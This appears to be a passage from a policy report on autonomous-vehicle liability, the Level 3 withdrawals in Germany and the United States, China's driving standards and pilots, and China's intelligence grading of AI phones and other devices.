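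The car's registered keeper, usually the owner, is liable for injury and damage regardless of whether the driver was at fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance covers this liability. The 2017 reform kept that rule for Level 3 and doubled the maximum payment for deaths and injuries in a crash caused by the automation, from €5 million to €10 million.

The manufacturer may have to pay if a defect in its system caused the crash. The victim can sue under product liability law, and an insurer that has already paid can try to recover the money. But the claimant generally has to prove the defect. The data recorder may show that Drive Pilot was in control, but that alone does not prove the system was defective. Britain has instead chosen to make a named company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself.

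In its 2021 and 2024 announcements, Mercedes told drivers what they could legally do while the car drove, but it did not promise to pay for crashes. A general statement that a company stands behind its system may add nothing to its existing duties under product liability law. A customer would need an enforceable promise, for example in the sales contract, to shift more of the cost to Mercedes. Regulation 157 requires Mercedes to keep the system safe, but Mercedes owes that duty to regulators, and it does not guarantee that the company will compensate every victim.

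### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, gave up before selling any Level 3 cars. In February 2025 it presented its system as ready for deployment, with eyes-off driving at up to 60 km/h, including at night and in bad weather. In August, Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) reported that the company had shelved it. Three people familiar with the matter cited high costs, technical problems and doubts about customers' interest. In a statement carried by Autocar Professional's *Stellantis suspends Level 3 Autonomous Driving Tech*, the company cited only "limited market demand" and maintained that the technology was ready.

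Mercedes followed in January 2026, when its representatives told WardsAuto that the updated S-Class would have a supervised "Level 2++" system in the United States instead of Drive Pilot. The company was moving its engineers to a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and to a Level 4 robotaxi, which was already in trials in Abu Dhabi. Dnistran calls the withdrawal temporary in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. That description fits the company's plans better than the headline does.

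electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (February 2026) reported that BMW would drop its Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series. BMW had introduced the system two years earlier, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Joachim Post, the company's head of research and development, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged.

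Mercedes and BMW now both emphasise Level 2. BMW's Level 3 option costs about €6,000, while the newer Level 2 system on its iX3 costs €1,450, according to BMWBlog. ArenaEV reports that Mercedes planned to charge $3,950 for three years of MB.Drive Assist Pro, its supervised system, on the smaller CLA. That system is now reaching its first users in Californian cities.

| System | Level | Where it works | Price |
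|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | 3 | Motorways, up to 95 km/h | From €5,950 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | 3 | Certain freeways in two states, up to 60 km/h | About $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 3 | German motorways, up to 60 km/h | About €6,000 |
| BMW's newer Level 2 system | 2 | Motorways, up to 130 km/h | €1,450 on the iX3 |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro, United States | 2 | City streets as well as motorways | $3,950 for three years |

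### Cost, conditions, demand and liability

Cost is a factor for every company. A Level 3 car needs backups for steering and braking because its driver may be watching a film when something breaks. Drive Pilot also relied on lidar, but Mercedes's newer Level 2 system does without it, according to Particle.news. Mercedes had ended its contract with the lidar supplier Luminar, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* lists supplier changes among the reasons for the pause. The companies have not published what the equipment costs them, and the €4,550 difference between BMW's two prices includes any profit it hoped to make.

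Customers might have accepted the price if they could have used the systems more often. Drive Pilot could give hours of free time to someone who commutes in daily traffic jams, but almost none to someone who mostly drives on open roads. S&P Global notes that the systems regularly switched themselves off, which disappointed customers. In Germany, Mercedes raised the system's maximum speed by more than half, to 95 km/h, without raising the price, yet decided to stop offering it about a year later. This gives some idea of how much the speed limit mattered, but it was not a test of Level 3 at normal speeds, because 95 km/h is still slow for a luxury car on a German motorway, where the recommended speed is 130 km/h.

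Weak demand is harder to treat as a separate cause, because it depends on the price and on what the system can do. BMW customers could compare Level 2 and Level 3 unusually directly, since BMW offered a Level 2 motorway assistant and the Level 3 system together in the 7 Series. Few seem to have thought the extra free time worth the money. Weak demand is also a convenient explanation for a company, since it places the problem with customers rather than the engineering. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that there was more to the decision, and that BMW had managed but not solved the difficulty of handing control back to a distracted driver.

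The evidence for liability is the weakest. Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) lists legal issues alongside cost and low demand, but this is the outlet's reading of the industry. The companies did not give liability as a reason, though they would have little to gain from telling customers they feared lawsuits. The timing also counts against liability as the main cause, because Mercedes and BMW launched their systems under liability rules that Germany had adopted in 2017 and so knew the risk beforehand. A new EU directive makes it easier to prove defects in complex software, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers Level 2 software too. Mercedes is still working on Level 3 driving at higher speeds and on robotaxis, in which no driver would share the blame.

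The most likely explanation is that the systems cost too much for the few situations where people could use them. Liability may still have contributed indirectly. A company that expects to be liable for a crash will install the second braking system and limit the car to conditions it can handle, and both choices make the product harder to sell.

### Whether approval pushes firms back to Level 2

Level 2 systems are also regulated in Europe, under separate UN approval rules. These rules set minimum safety requirements for driver control assistance but leave the driver in charge, which makes a faster and more widely usable product possible. Particle.news' *BMW Drops Level 3 on 7 Series Facelift* reports that BMW's replacement allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h and is certified for use in 60 countries. BMW customers can therefore drive hands-off at more than twice the speed the Level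 3 system allowed, for about a quarter of the price, but they must watch the road.

This gives a company good reason to choose Level 2 even if its engineers could build a decent Level 3 system. But responsibility for crashes may not be why companies choose Level 2, because it needs less equipment and would be cheaper even if liability were the same.

Company accounts could help separate the two. Liability would look like a serious deterrent if Mercedes or BMW had set aside large sums for Level 3 claims, or if insurers had charged them much more to cover the system, but not if most of the extra cost was for lidar and backup brakes. Comparing two countries would also be useful, provided the same car was legal in both and the main difference was who paid after a crash. China's first Level 3 permits may eventually offer some evidence, although China's market and traffic differ from Germany's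 in many other ways.

Mercedes's promised 130 km/h system would be a better test. If it sells well, Drive Pilot's main problem was probably its narrow conditions. It would be more revealing if Mercedes built a car that met the Level 3 requirements at that speed, in a country that allowed it, and still told the driver to watch the road. Stellantis comes close to this case because it says its system is ready but has not launched it. However, Reuters heard about technical problems that conflict with this claim, and no outside test has settled the matter.

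Judging the effect on safety would require separate evidence. Drive Pilot operated mostly in slow motorway traffic, where serious crashes are relatively rare, while the new Level 2 systems also work at high speed or on city streets. A fair comparison would need crash rates for similar drivers on the same roads, including periods when a supervising driver prevented a crash or had stopped paying attention.

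## China's limits on driver-assistance advertising and its first Level 3 cars

China approved its first two Level 3 car models in December 2025, a month before Mercedes-Benz said it would leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. A year later, private buyers still can't get either Chinese model. They could buy Level 2 cars, which companies often advertised as more than Level 2. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which approves car models for sale in China, has therefore had to restrain companies that claimed too much while helping a few of them reach Level 3.

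### Selling Level 2 as almost Level 3

Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at the ministry, told an industry forum in March 2025 that 57.3% of new passenger cars in China had come with Level 2 over the past year. Having Level 2 did little to set a car apart, so companies advertised how far their systems went beyond the basics. 李 and 王 reported from the forum in the China Securities Journal (*“敢赔才是真L3！” AI驱动高阶智驾发展提速*) that "high-level smart driving" and "smart driving for all" had become the industry's main selling points. The second slogan was about price. An executive of the carmaker GAC said that systems able to follow a navigation route on motorways and city streets were spreading to cars costing 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $14,000 to $28,000).

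Labels such as "L2.9" and "quasi-L3" went further. SAE rules out fractional levels, which can mislead drivers. "L2.9" suggests that the car does nearly all the work of a Level 3 car, but its driver has to watch the road as much as any other Level 2 driver.

Some people in the industry disliked this. Yu Qian, who runs the self-driving company QCraft, told the forum that Level 3 was not a marketing slogan and that the only real test was whether the carmaker dared to pay for crashes. Yu's test is stricter than German law, which does not make the manufacturer pay for every crash. The test's main attraction is that it would make the Level 3 label expensive to use, but a rich enough company could pass it with a car that crashed often. Ouyang Minggao, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought it was too early to promote automated driving for everyone.

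### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the evening of 29 March 2025, during the forum, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three university students. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, had started selling the SU7 a year earlier. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that handles speed, lane changes and motorway slip roads.

Most of what is known about the last few seconds before the crash comes from data the car sent to Xiaomi, which Xiaomi then published. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, the car was travelling at 116 km/h through roadworks when it detected an obstacle, issued a warning and handed control to the driver. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second and the car crashed three seconds later, at 97 km/h. Carscoops adds that the driver steered left and pressed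 the brake to 31%, then 38%.

The car covered about 120 metres in those four seconds. UN Regulation 157 requires a warning of at least ten seconds, which at 116 km/h would have given the driver about 320 metres, but this rule applies only to Level 3. Fortune (2025) reported that the car's driver-assistance system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had issued alerts in that time because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel.

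The cause is less clear. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) suggests that the system may have been unable to detect small obstacles such as traffic cones. 虎嗅网's *小米SU7* (2026), a Chinese business site's retrospective on the car, presents the crash as exposing a weakness of camera-only systems. Both explanations are plausible, but no official finding supports either. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reported at the time that the city of Tongling had set up an investigation team, but there is no sign that the team has published its conclusions.

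The cause of the fire is also disputed. Global Times cited local media reports in which people who said they were the victims' relatives blamed locked doors and a burning battery. Xiaomi believed the fire had started in the cabin but had not yet had access to the wreck.

No one has shown that advertising played a part, either. A driver who takes her hands off the wheel may still be watching the road, and the published data do not show where this driver was looking. She was not the registered owner, so she may never have seen the material that helped sell the car.

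In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s over a defect in their driver-assistance system, according to 虎嗅网. The recall is good evidence that the system needed fixing but does not show that the defect caused this crash. Every version of the new SU7, released in 2026, has lidar.

### The limits of April 2025

The ministry tightened its rules the month after the crash. *汽车业稳增长方案为L3级智驾迈出关键一步*, an article by 韩 in the Securities Times that September, lists three restrictions from that year. Carmakers could no longer use vague terms such as "automated driving" and "high-level smart driving" in product advertising, could not run public tests without approval, and faced new controls on over-the-air software updates.

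The controls on tests and updates probably matter as much as the limits on advertising language. A company that can send an unfinished feature to its customers' cars can advertise it months before a more careful rival, and its customers do the testing. Requiring approval reduces that lead, but it may also delay repairs.

China's restrictions were much broader than California's order against Tesla, which in the end concerned a single word. In August 2026 the ministry and three other agencies began a year-long campaign on vehicle quality. Among other things, they are checking whether carmakers' marketing matches what their products can do and whether companies have tested their driver assistance properly. This information comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled using language models and checked with help from experts in China. The campaign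 suggests that the limits of April 2025 were hard to enforce and had not solved the problem.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guidance for lower courts on disputes involving AI. Under the guidance, consumers can bring claims against a carmaker or seller whose false or misleading statements about a car's automation level, intelligence or performance have harmed their lawful interests. 刘 (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, expects this to cover phrases such as "high-level smart driving" and "quasi-L3". Such claims could recover some of what a company earned from an inflated label, but courts will first have to calculate the loss, which the judge in the Tesla case considered impractical.

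### The permits of December 2025

On 15 December 2025 the ministry approved the Deepal SL03, made by the state-owned carmaker Changan, and the Arcfox Alpha S, made by a unit of the Beijing carmaker BAIC. *China grants first-ever L3 autonomous driving approvals* (Ma, 2025) reports that the Deepal may drive itself only in traffic jams, at up to 50 km/h, and that the Arcfox has a limit of 80 km/h. Each must stay in a single lane and on named roads in one city.

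| | Deepal SL03 | Arcfox Alpha S |
|---|---|---|
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Top speed at Level 3 | 50 km/h, in traffic jams | 80 km/h |
| Roads | Sections of urban expressway, including the Inner Ring and New Inner Ring | Sections of the Beijing–Taipei, Airport North Line and Daxing Airport expressways |
| Who runs the cars | Changan Cheliang Technology | A group of organisations led by BAIC |
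| Cars registered | 46 | 3 |

The approvals follow pilot rules that four ministries issued in November 2023. 段, 王 and colleagues (2023), in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, a law firm's commentary, explain that a carmaker must apply jointly with an organisation that will operate the cars. Once the model passes the product review, the operator may use it within a limited area, with a safety officer in the driver's seat. According to 钛媒体's *L3爆发前夜*, an industry analysis from September 2026, the manufacturer is responsible for the quality and consistency of the cars, and the operator for road safety, network security and data security.

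The operators' drivers may look away from the road, but they may not close their eyes for long, undo their seat belts or leave the seat. If the car detects any of this, it asks them to take over. *首批L3级车型获准入许可 自动驾驶向商业化应用迈出关键一步* (王 and 王, 2025), in the People's Daily, also reports that the Arcfox has 34 sensors, three of them lidars. The Deepal has backups for seven functions, including steering, braking and power, so that it can slow down and stop safely after a single failure.

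The Beijing News' *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) reports that the Arcfox disables its Level 3 function on any road outside the approved sections. In Chongqing, a notice from 重庆市经济和信息化委员会, *关于指定开放智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点路段的通告* (2024), had opened about 89 km of urban expressway and 37 km of ordinary streets to pilots of intelligent connected vehicles, but the Deepal's permit covers only expressways.

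These permits differ from the test licences that many Chinese companies already held. A BAIC official said that earlier "L3 licenses" had only allowed testing on designated roads (Wu, 2025, *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*). Soon after the ministry's decision, BYD, Li Auto, XPeng, Xiaomi and others announced that they had obtained Level 3 test permits (Li, 2026, *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers*). A customer who sees a brand advertise "an L3 permit" may well assume that the government has approved the car in the showroom, when the brand only has permission to test a different system.

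### Whether private buyers can get one

In December 2025, only professionally certified drivers could operate Changan's 46 Level 3 Deepals, according to Caixin's *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self-Driving Fleet on Public Roads* (2025). A Changan manager told the People's Daily that members of the public could book a ride through an app, as they would a taxi.

Nothing suggests that this has changed. In September 2026, 钛媒体 wrote that consumers could not yet buy a Level 3 car at a dealership, and gave the same totals of 46 and three. According to 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026), Guo Shougang, who heads the ministry department in charge of the permits, said on 22 October that a second round of approvals was under way, but he named no new models. He also said that officials would keep strengthening their monitoring of the cars.

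The companies expect sales to begin in a year or two. AutoTechInsight's *Huawei outlines Level 3-to-Level 4 autonomy rollout with 2026 low-speed pilots* reports that Huawei, which supplies the Arcfox's driving system, aims for large-scale Level 3 sales in 2027. BYD is more cautious. According to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), the company announced a permit on 2 December 2026 to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, but one of its senior vice-presidents had said in October that commercial use might come in 2028.

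So evidence from China doesn't yet show whether enough drivers will pay for Level 3, a question raised by the German withdrawals. Caixin reports that Deepal wants to bring the cost of its system below 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) in its next generation of cars. Buyers would probably pay more than that, because the figure is a cost rather than a price.

### The mandatory standards of 2026

Until 2026 China had no mandatory national safety standard written specifically for Level 2, Level 3 or Level 4 driving. It now has two, and companies may not make, import or sell a product that fails an applicable mandatory standard.

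The Level 2 standard, GB 47955-2026, appeared in June 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers what Chinese regulators call combined driver assistance. The definition 刘 reports closely matches SAE's Level 2. A system that needs the driver's constant attention counts as driver assistance no matter how many streets it can handle, so "L2.9" has no legal meaning.

The standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, followed on 30 July. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that it applies to passenger and freight vehicles from 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes how a manufacturer has to show this:

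- The manufacturer needs a process for managing safety throughout the product's life, and a safety file containing its evidence. Inspectors review both.
- The system has to meet requirements for switching on, driving, switching off and communicating with the person in the car. At Level 3 it must also monitor whether that person is able to take over.
- Outside testers then check the manufacturer's claims on a track, on public roads and in simulation.

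Driver monitoring is the most important safeguard at Level 3, because the system depends on someone who is allowed to look elsewhere. A February 2026 draft also requires the system to start reducing the risk by itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over (Internet Info Agency, 2026). UN Regulation 157 has similar rules, and the ministry says the Chinese standard covers all the core technical requirements of the global regulation adopted in June 2026.

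The manufacturer must also train users and tell them what the system can do. This demands more than the advertising limits, since a company must explain the system correctly as well as avoid the wrong words.

A separate mandatory standard covers software updates after the sale, and has applied to new models seeking approval since July 2026. It matters because, as 钛媒体 points out, test results for one version of the software do not automatically hold for the next. A data-recording standard has been in force since January 2026. Together, the two standards should let an investigator establish which software was driving, which mattered less when a supervising driver was always responsible.

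The ministry approved the Deepal and the Arcfox about seven months before the Level 3 standard was final and a year and a half before it takes effect. The pilot had other safeguards. Both models had passed product tests and a safety assessment under its rules, and it involved only 49 cars, with trained drivers and low speed limits. Approving the models this early would have been much harder to defend if the public had been able to buy them.

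### The draft traffic law and responsibility for crashes

China's Road Traffic Safety Law does not yet have special rules for automated cars. A draft revision, which the national legislature first considered on 25 August 2026, would add a chapter of nine articles on them. The public could comment until 26 September, and legislators may still change the draft.

Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for traffic violations that occur while a car's automated driving is on. A company that says the system had nothing to do with the violation must prove it. If a BAIC Level 3 car speeds on the Daxing Airport Expressway with the system on and the person in the driver's seat reading, the police would deal with BAIC. If the system was off, or the car had only driver assistance, they would deal with the driver, as they do now.

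The Supreme People's Court's guidance leaves compensation for injuries to existing civil and traffic laws, which let victims claim against a manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. If a defect and a driver's mistake both contributed to a Level 2 crash, the guidance confirms that victims can claim against the driver and the company together. 刘 connects this with a common complaint that driver-assistance systems switch themselves off a second before impact and leave the driver responsible. The driver does remain responsible under a guiding criminal case the same court published in February 2026, which held that a person who turns on driver assistance is still the one driving. But switching off at the last moment would not protect a carmaker whose system was defective.

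Victims in such cases have had trouble getting evidence because the company holds the data. The court's guidance allows judges to order carmakers, sellers and operators to hand over complete records from the driving system. If it had applied to the SU7 crash, a court could have ordered Xiaomi to provide more than the selected figures it published.

Under the draft, a qualified outside body would test whether an automated model obeys traffic rules, and the model would have to pass before it could be approved. Officials published a proposed method for this test in September 2026. The manufacturer would have to prevent the system from being switched on outside the conditions it was designed for, and could not describe or advertise the car in a way that contradicts those conditions. The authorities could suspend a system that proved dangerous or order a recall.

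At present, a carmaker that hints at Level 3 gets some of the sales benefit while the driver carries the responsibility. Under the draft, a carmaker that actually offers Level 3 would be responsible for violations and face outside tests and a heavier burden of proof. That would strengthen the incentive to hint at Level 3 without offering it, making it more important to police the advertising. It could also lead Chinese firms to focus on Level 2, as Mercedes and BMW have done. The strength of this effect will depend on the penalties, which the draft leaves for later rules.

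### Shanghai's targets for 2027

Chinese cities compete for car factories and technology companies, and some have set goals by autonomy level. In January 2026, three Shanghai city departments issued an action plan to make the city a world leader in automated driving (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划*, 2026). By 2027, Level 4 buses, taxis and heavy trucks are to provide more than 6 million passenger trips and carry more than 800,000 standard containers. The plan also calls for Level 4 vehicles to be in mass production and for cars with Level 2 or Level 3 functions to make up over 90% of the new cars built in the city.

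Shanghai could meet the 90% target without any Level 3 cars, because the target counts Level 2 and Level 3 together. The passenger and freight targets put more pressure on companies and officials, because only Level 4 vehicles count towards them. At Yangshan port, for example, automated trucks have been driving in convoys with people in the front and rear vehicles, and the plan calls for a move towards trucks that travel separately with nobody on board.

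The plan includes safety measures, including real-time vehicle monitoring, training for safety officers and arrangements for emergencies. It gives priority to driving software that has passed a test and assessment. But none of its numerical targets measures a safety outcome. An official who is short of the passenger target can get closer to it by allowing more vehicles on the road, but not by delaying a company whose crash rate looks too high.

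Unlike China's earlier battery subsidies, the plan offers no payment for meeting these targets. Local governments offer a more tangible reward by allowing operators to run vehicles with fewer staff and charge for the service. Under Shanghai's rules for testing and demonstration, in force since 30 October 2026, an operator needs one remote safety officer for each driverless vehicle by default, but with approval an officer may supervise up to three. For a fleet of 300 taxis, approval could cut the number of officers on duty from 300 to 100.

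These permissions come with conditions. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a stranded driverless vehicle in Shanghai must put itself in a low-risk state, and staff must be sent to it within 15 minutes. Certain serious crashes lead to immediate suspension. Commercial services must also meet vehicle approval and registration requirements. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, requires companies to complete a minimum amount of testing and demonstration and have insurance before charging passengers. Yantai, in Shandong, reserves one of its schemes for slow vehicles at Level 4 or above, such as delivery vans and street sweepers, and sets testing thresholds and speed limits for them.

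All this is better than paying for a level alone, but the effect on safety depends largely on what officials require before they approve three vehicles per officer. If they require low rates of crashes and calls for remote help, companies save on wages by operating safely. But a company can qualify just by driving a lot if officials mainly require many kilometres of testing, even if its system has not become much safer.

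### National limits, local targets and staged deployment

A company can comply with both policies, because the ministry restricts the advertising of Level 2 systems, while Shanghai's most demanding targets concern Level 4. This is therefore not simply a cautious national government holding back ambitious cities. The policies also support each other to some extent, because companies that can't profit from claiming a higher level than their systems have reached have more reason to build systems that reach it.

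The national government also has targets. In September 2026 nine central agencies issued a plan for the car industry that calls for automated vehicles to be in large-scale use by 2030 on motorways, urban expressways and some city streets. It also calls for them to be substantially safer than human drivers, a target that Shanghai's plan lacks. This difference is more likely to cause conflict than the plans' ambition, especially as 2027 approaches and the city compares its passenger numbers with its target.

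The risk is limited for private cars, because Shanghai can't approve a model for sale. It has more influence over taxis, buses and port trucks, since it decides which roads to open and how many staff an operator needs. There is no evidence so far that its targets have led a company to launch too early. If crashes or breakdowns that would have led to a suspension in 2026 no longer do so in 2027, the passenger target would be a plausible reason.

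The argument for deploying in stages is that some problems appear only in real traffic, and a small pilot limits the harm while engineers and regulators find them. Guo Shougang told the October conference that China had issued more than 20,000 test licences and that test vehicles had driven over 220 million km. He argued that this experience helps companies verify their products' safety before mass production. Fu Bingfeng, of the national carmakers' association, told Li that the approach was "policy-first, pilot breakthroughs and phased promotion". In Yicai's *Changan Auto Gets China's First L3 Self-Driving EV License Plate*, Changan said its pilot was meant to complete safety checks and help standards mature, not to show off the most advanced technology.

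This is a good argument for starting small, but 49 cars can't show that Level 3 is safe enough for everyone. Suppose each of them drives 100,000 km in a year with the system on, which is generous for cars that can use it only on a few expressways. Together they would cover 4.9 million km. If serious crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after a year without a serious crash, the highest rate still compatible with the record would be about

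3 / 4,900,000, or one serious crash per 1.6 million km.

Human drivers go many times that distance between fatal crashes, so a perfect first year would rule out a very dangerous system but could not show whether the system is safer than people or several times worse. The 220 million km of testing is also limited evidence, because it combines many companies' systems and software versions, and test vehicles often have staff ready to step in.

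The pilot can still produce evidence about more frequent events, such as how often the car asks for help, how quickly drivers respond and how often it has to stop by itself. Professional drivers will probably respond better than private owners, so these figures may look too good. William Li, founder of the carmaker NIO, told the same conference that insurers and other outside bodies should report how often automated cars crash, so that customers can see whether they are safer than human drivers. Neither the ministry nor the companies have published such figures for the first 49 cars. Publishing them before the second round of permits would give regulators, and eventually buyers, a better way to judge the cars than their automation level.

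## China's intelligence grades for phones, computers and other devices

China's industry ministry launched intelligence grades for phones, computers and other devices in May 2026, nearly three months before it published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving. These device grades run from L1 to L4 and describe how much of a job a device can do for its owner. An L1 phone carries out one clear command. An L3 phone can take a loosely worded request, split it into steps and use several apps to complete it.

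Unlike the SAE driving levels, these grades explicitly rank devices by intelligence. This makes the grades easier to advertise and to tie money to.

### What the standard contains

The standard is GB/Z 177-2026, *Intelligence Grading of Artificial Intelligence Terminal*, where "terminal" means a device that people use directly. The ministry issued it with the commerce ministry and the market regulator. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the standard is meant to make evaluation consistent, improve products and protect users.

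"GB" marks a Chinese national standard, and "Z" marks this one as guidance. *AI Agent手机下半场，国标L3只是起点* (张, 2026) explains that the standard gives the industry a common yardstick, and that phones can be sold without meeting it. Makers can ignore it, whereas the two driving standards of 2026 are mandatory.

SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026), from a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists the nine parts of the standards. Two set out the general method, and the other seven cover phones and tablets, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. All seven use the same four labels, but the tests and thresholds depend on the hardware, so a speaker and a laptop that share device grade L3 have passed different tests.

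Testers assess five abilities: perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning. 张 reports that these divide into 14 narrower ones, such as planning a task and using tools (the apps and system functions that the AI can operate). The grade applies to the whole device, so a phone with an excellent AI model would not reach device grade L3 if the model could only answer questions in a chat window. A phone with a modest model might reach it if the model worked well with the phone's apps and memory.

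The standard calls device grade L4 "collaborative" but lists its requirements as still to be determined. The standard's part on phones and tablets has test methods only for the first three grades.

Device makers played a large part in the drafting. SESEC (2025) describes a three-day meeting in Beijing in May 2025 where more than 200 experts from companies worked on the first proposals, after speeches by officials from the industry and commerce ministries. Lenovo, the computer maker, says it took part throughout. Standards bodies everywhere rely on companies because companies know what their products can do, but this also means that firms hoping to sell high-grade devices helped decide what a high grade would require.

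### A weekend trip at three device grades

张 explains the grades with the example of someone asking a phone to arrange a weekend trip to Hangzhou.

A phone at device grade L1, the "response" grade, can't do much with this request. It can only carry out specific one-step instructions, such as opening the calendar or setting a reminder for Saturday morning, so the owner has to do all the planning.

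At device grade L2, the "tool" grade, the phone can recognize a simple intention and follow steps that its designers have set out. It might look up the weather in Hangzhou and write an itinerary in the conversation, leaving the owner to act on it. It mostly stores only the current conversation. 张 compares a phone at this grade to an ordinary phone with the chatbot app Doubao installed, and thinks the assistants on most current phones are already at L2.

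Device grade L3 is the "assistance" grade. In 张's example, a phone at this grade helps its owner plan a trip. It first asks about anything it needs to know, such as the dates and the budget, then checks trains and weather, narrows down the hotels, draws up a schedule and puts it in the calendar. If the owner said on an earlier trip that she dislikes early trains and wants to stay near the lake, the phone takes that into account without being told again. It hands the decision back to her when the task reaches a payment, sensitive data or a step that cannot be reversed.

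The owner of a phone at device grade L3 has less to do, but she is less likely to notice a mistake. She would see the wrong date while booking the hotel herself on an L2 phone, but on an L3 phone she may see it only on the payment screen, if she reads it carefully.

### The phone test

To earn a grade, a phone has to work in at least three typical scenarios. At least 80% of the tool-use tasks must reach the target difficulty, though 张's description doesn't make entirely clear whether this is a pass mark or a rule about how hard the tasks must be. By default, the phone has five minutes for each task and may try up to three times. Testers turn the network off to check what the phone can do alone, and on to check what it can do with help from the cloud.

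To reach device grade L3, a phone must also keep at least three kinds of information in its long-term memory, such as basic facts about the user, favourite tools, past conversations, places the user often visits, appointments and habits. The phone may send difficult reasoning to the cloud and does not have to keep learning as it is used.

This is a real test, which SAE's scale lacks, and it covers complete tasks. But allowing three attempts can make an unreliable phone look dependable. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site, points out that small failure rates add up over a long task. If each step works 95% of the time and a booking takes ten steps, the phone will complete the whole booking only about 60% of the time. Suppose one success in three attempts is enough, and that the attempts are independent. A phone that finishes a task with probability *p* on a single try then passes with probability

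1 − (1 − *p*)³.

With *p* at 60%, the result is about 94%. A phone that fails two bookings in five would nearly always pass this task.

A failed attempt in a laboratory wastes a few minutes, but one at home may buy a ticket for the wrong day. Phones also have to handle changing app layouts, expired logins and poor connections, which a fixed set of tasks can only partly reproduce. Zhidongxi would like makers to report how often a device succeeds on the first try, how well it recovers from errors and how often a person has to take over. The first results included none of these figures.

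### Whether safeguards count towards the grade

赛迪研究院 (2026), a research institute under the industry ministry, worked with a software testing centre to write the clearest official explanation. It covers the five abilities, the use of the cloud and how testers reach a verdict. It mentions no credit for protecting privacy, confirming a payment, or letting the user stop or undo an action.

Two weeks after the launch, Zhang Linshan and Gong Piming, who work at an institute under the state planning commission, wrote in the Economic Daily that the system should set out graded requirements for data security and privacy, which suggests that the standard does not already contain detailed ones. The memory requirement works against privacy, because a phone needs to remember several kinds of personal information to reach device grade L3. The offline test may help privacy a little, since it gives makers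 a reason to build features that work without sending data to the cloud.

The grade also doesn't seem to cover whether owners can stop or undo what the phone does. 张 advises phone buyers to check for themselves whether they can see, pause and reverse each step, as well as looking at the certificate. An undo function is particularly useful when the phone has misunderstood a request, because the owner may have approved every step without noticing the mistake. A maker that added one would apparently get no higher grade for it.

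It is less clear how the grades treat confirmation before payment. In one test task described by Zhidongxi, a tablet has to use a shopping app to buy a cinema ticket like one the user has bought before. It must find the earlier purchase, choose the right film, cinema, showing and seat, and then return control to the user for payment. Lenovo's tablets passed at device grade L3, so handing over at the payment screen evidently does not make a device fail. However, this account comes from an article built around interviews with Lenovo, and it doesn't establish that a device would lose marks for paying without asking.

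Device grade L3 requires a phone to ask when it lacks information, which is a useful safeguard because a phone that guesses the dates can book the wrong weekend. It is less clear what happens to a phone that asks more than it strictly needs to, for example before it sends a message or shares the owner's location. There is no public rule on whether the five-minute clock stops while the phone waits for an answer. If the clock keeps running, ten questions that each take the tester 15 seconds to answer would use up half the time, and a maker worried about failing would have a reason to remove some of them.

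Separate rules for the payments industry fill part of the gap. *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线* (吴, 2026) reports that payments by AI agents still generally need a person's final approval. Guided by China's central bank, the national payments association has issued a convention under which its members are to develop ways of identifying agents, sign agreements with users that limit what an agent may do, and cap transactions. In June 2026, WeChat Pay introduced a separate wallet for AI spending, so that an agent that makes a mistake cannot spend the rest of the user's money.

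These measures matter because Alipay alone had handled more than 300 million AI payments by the end of June. But they protect little besides money. A phone can also do harm by deleting photographs, cancelling a booking or sending a private document to the wrong colleague. The payments convention would not help with those mistakes, and a device grade apparently gives makers no credit for preventing them.

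### The fifth level in the earlier proposal

An earlier industry scheme went further than the national standard. In July 2024, an association of phone companies began a research project on grading devices. CAICT, another institute under the industry ministry, led the project with the phone makers Honor, vivo, Huawei and OPPO, according to CAICT's *For the first time, the industry consensus has reached*. More than 20 other companies took part, including Lenovo, Xiaomi, Qualcomm and Samsung.

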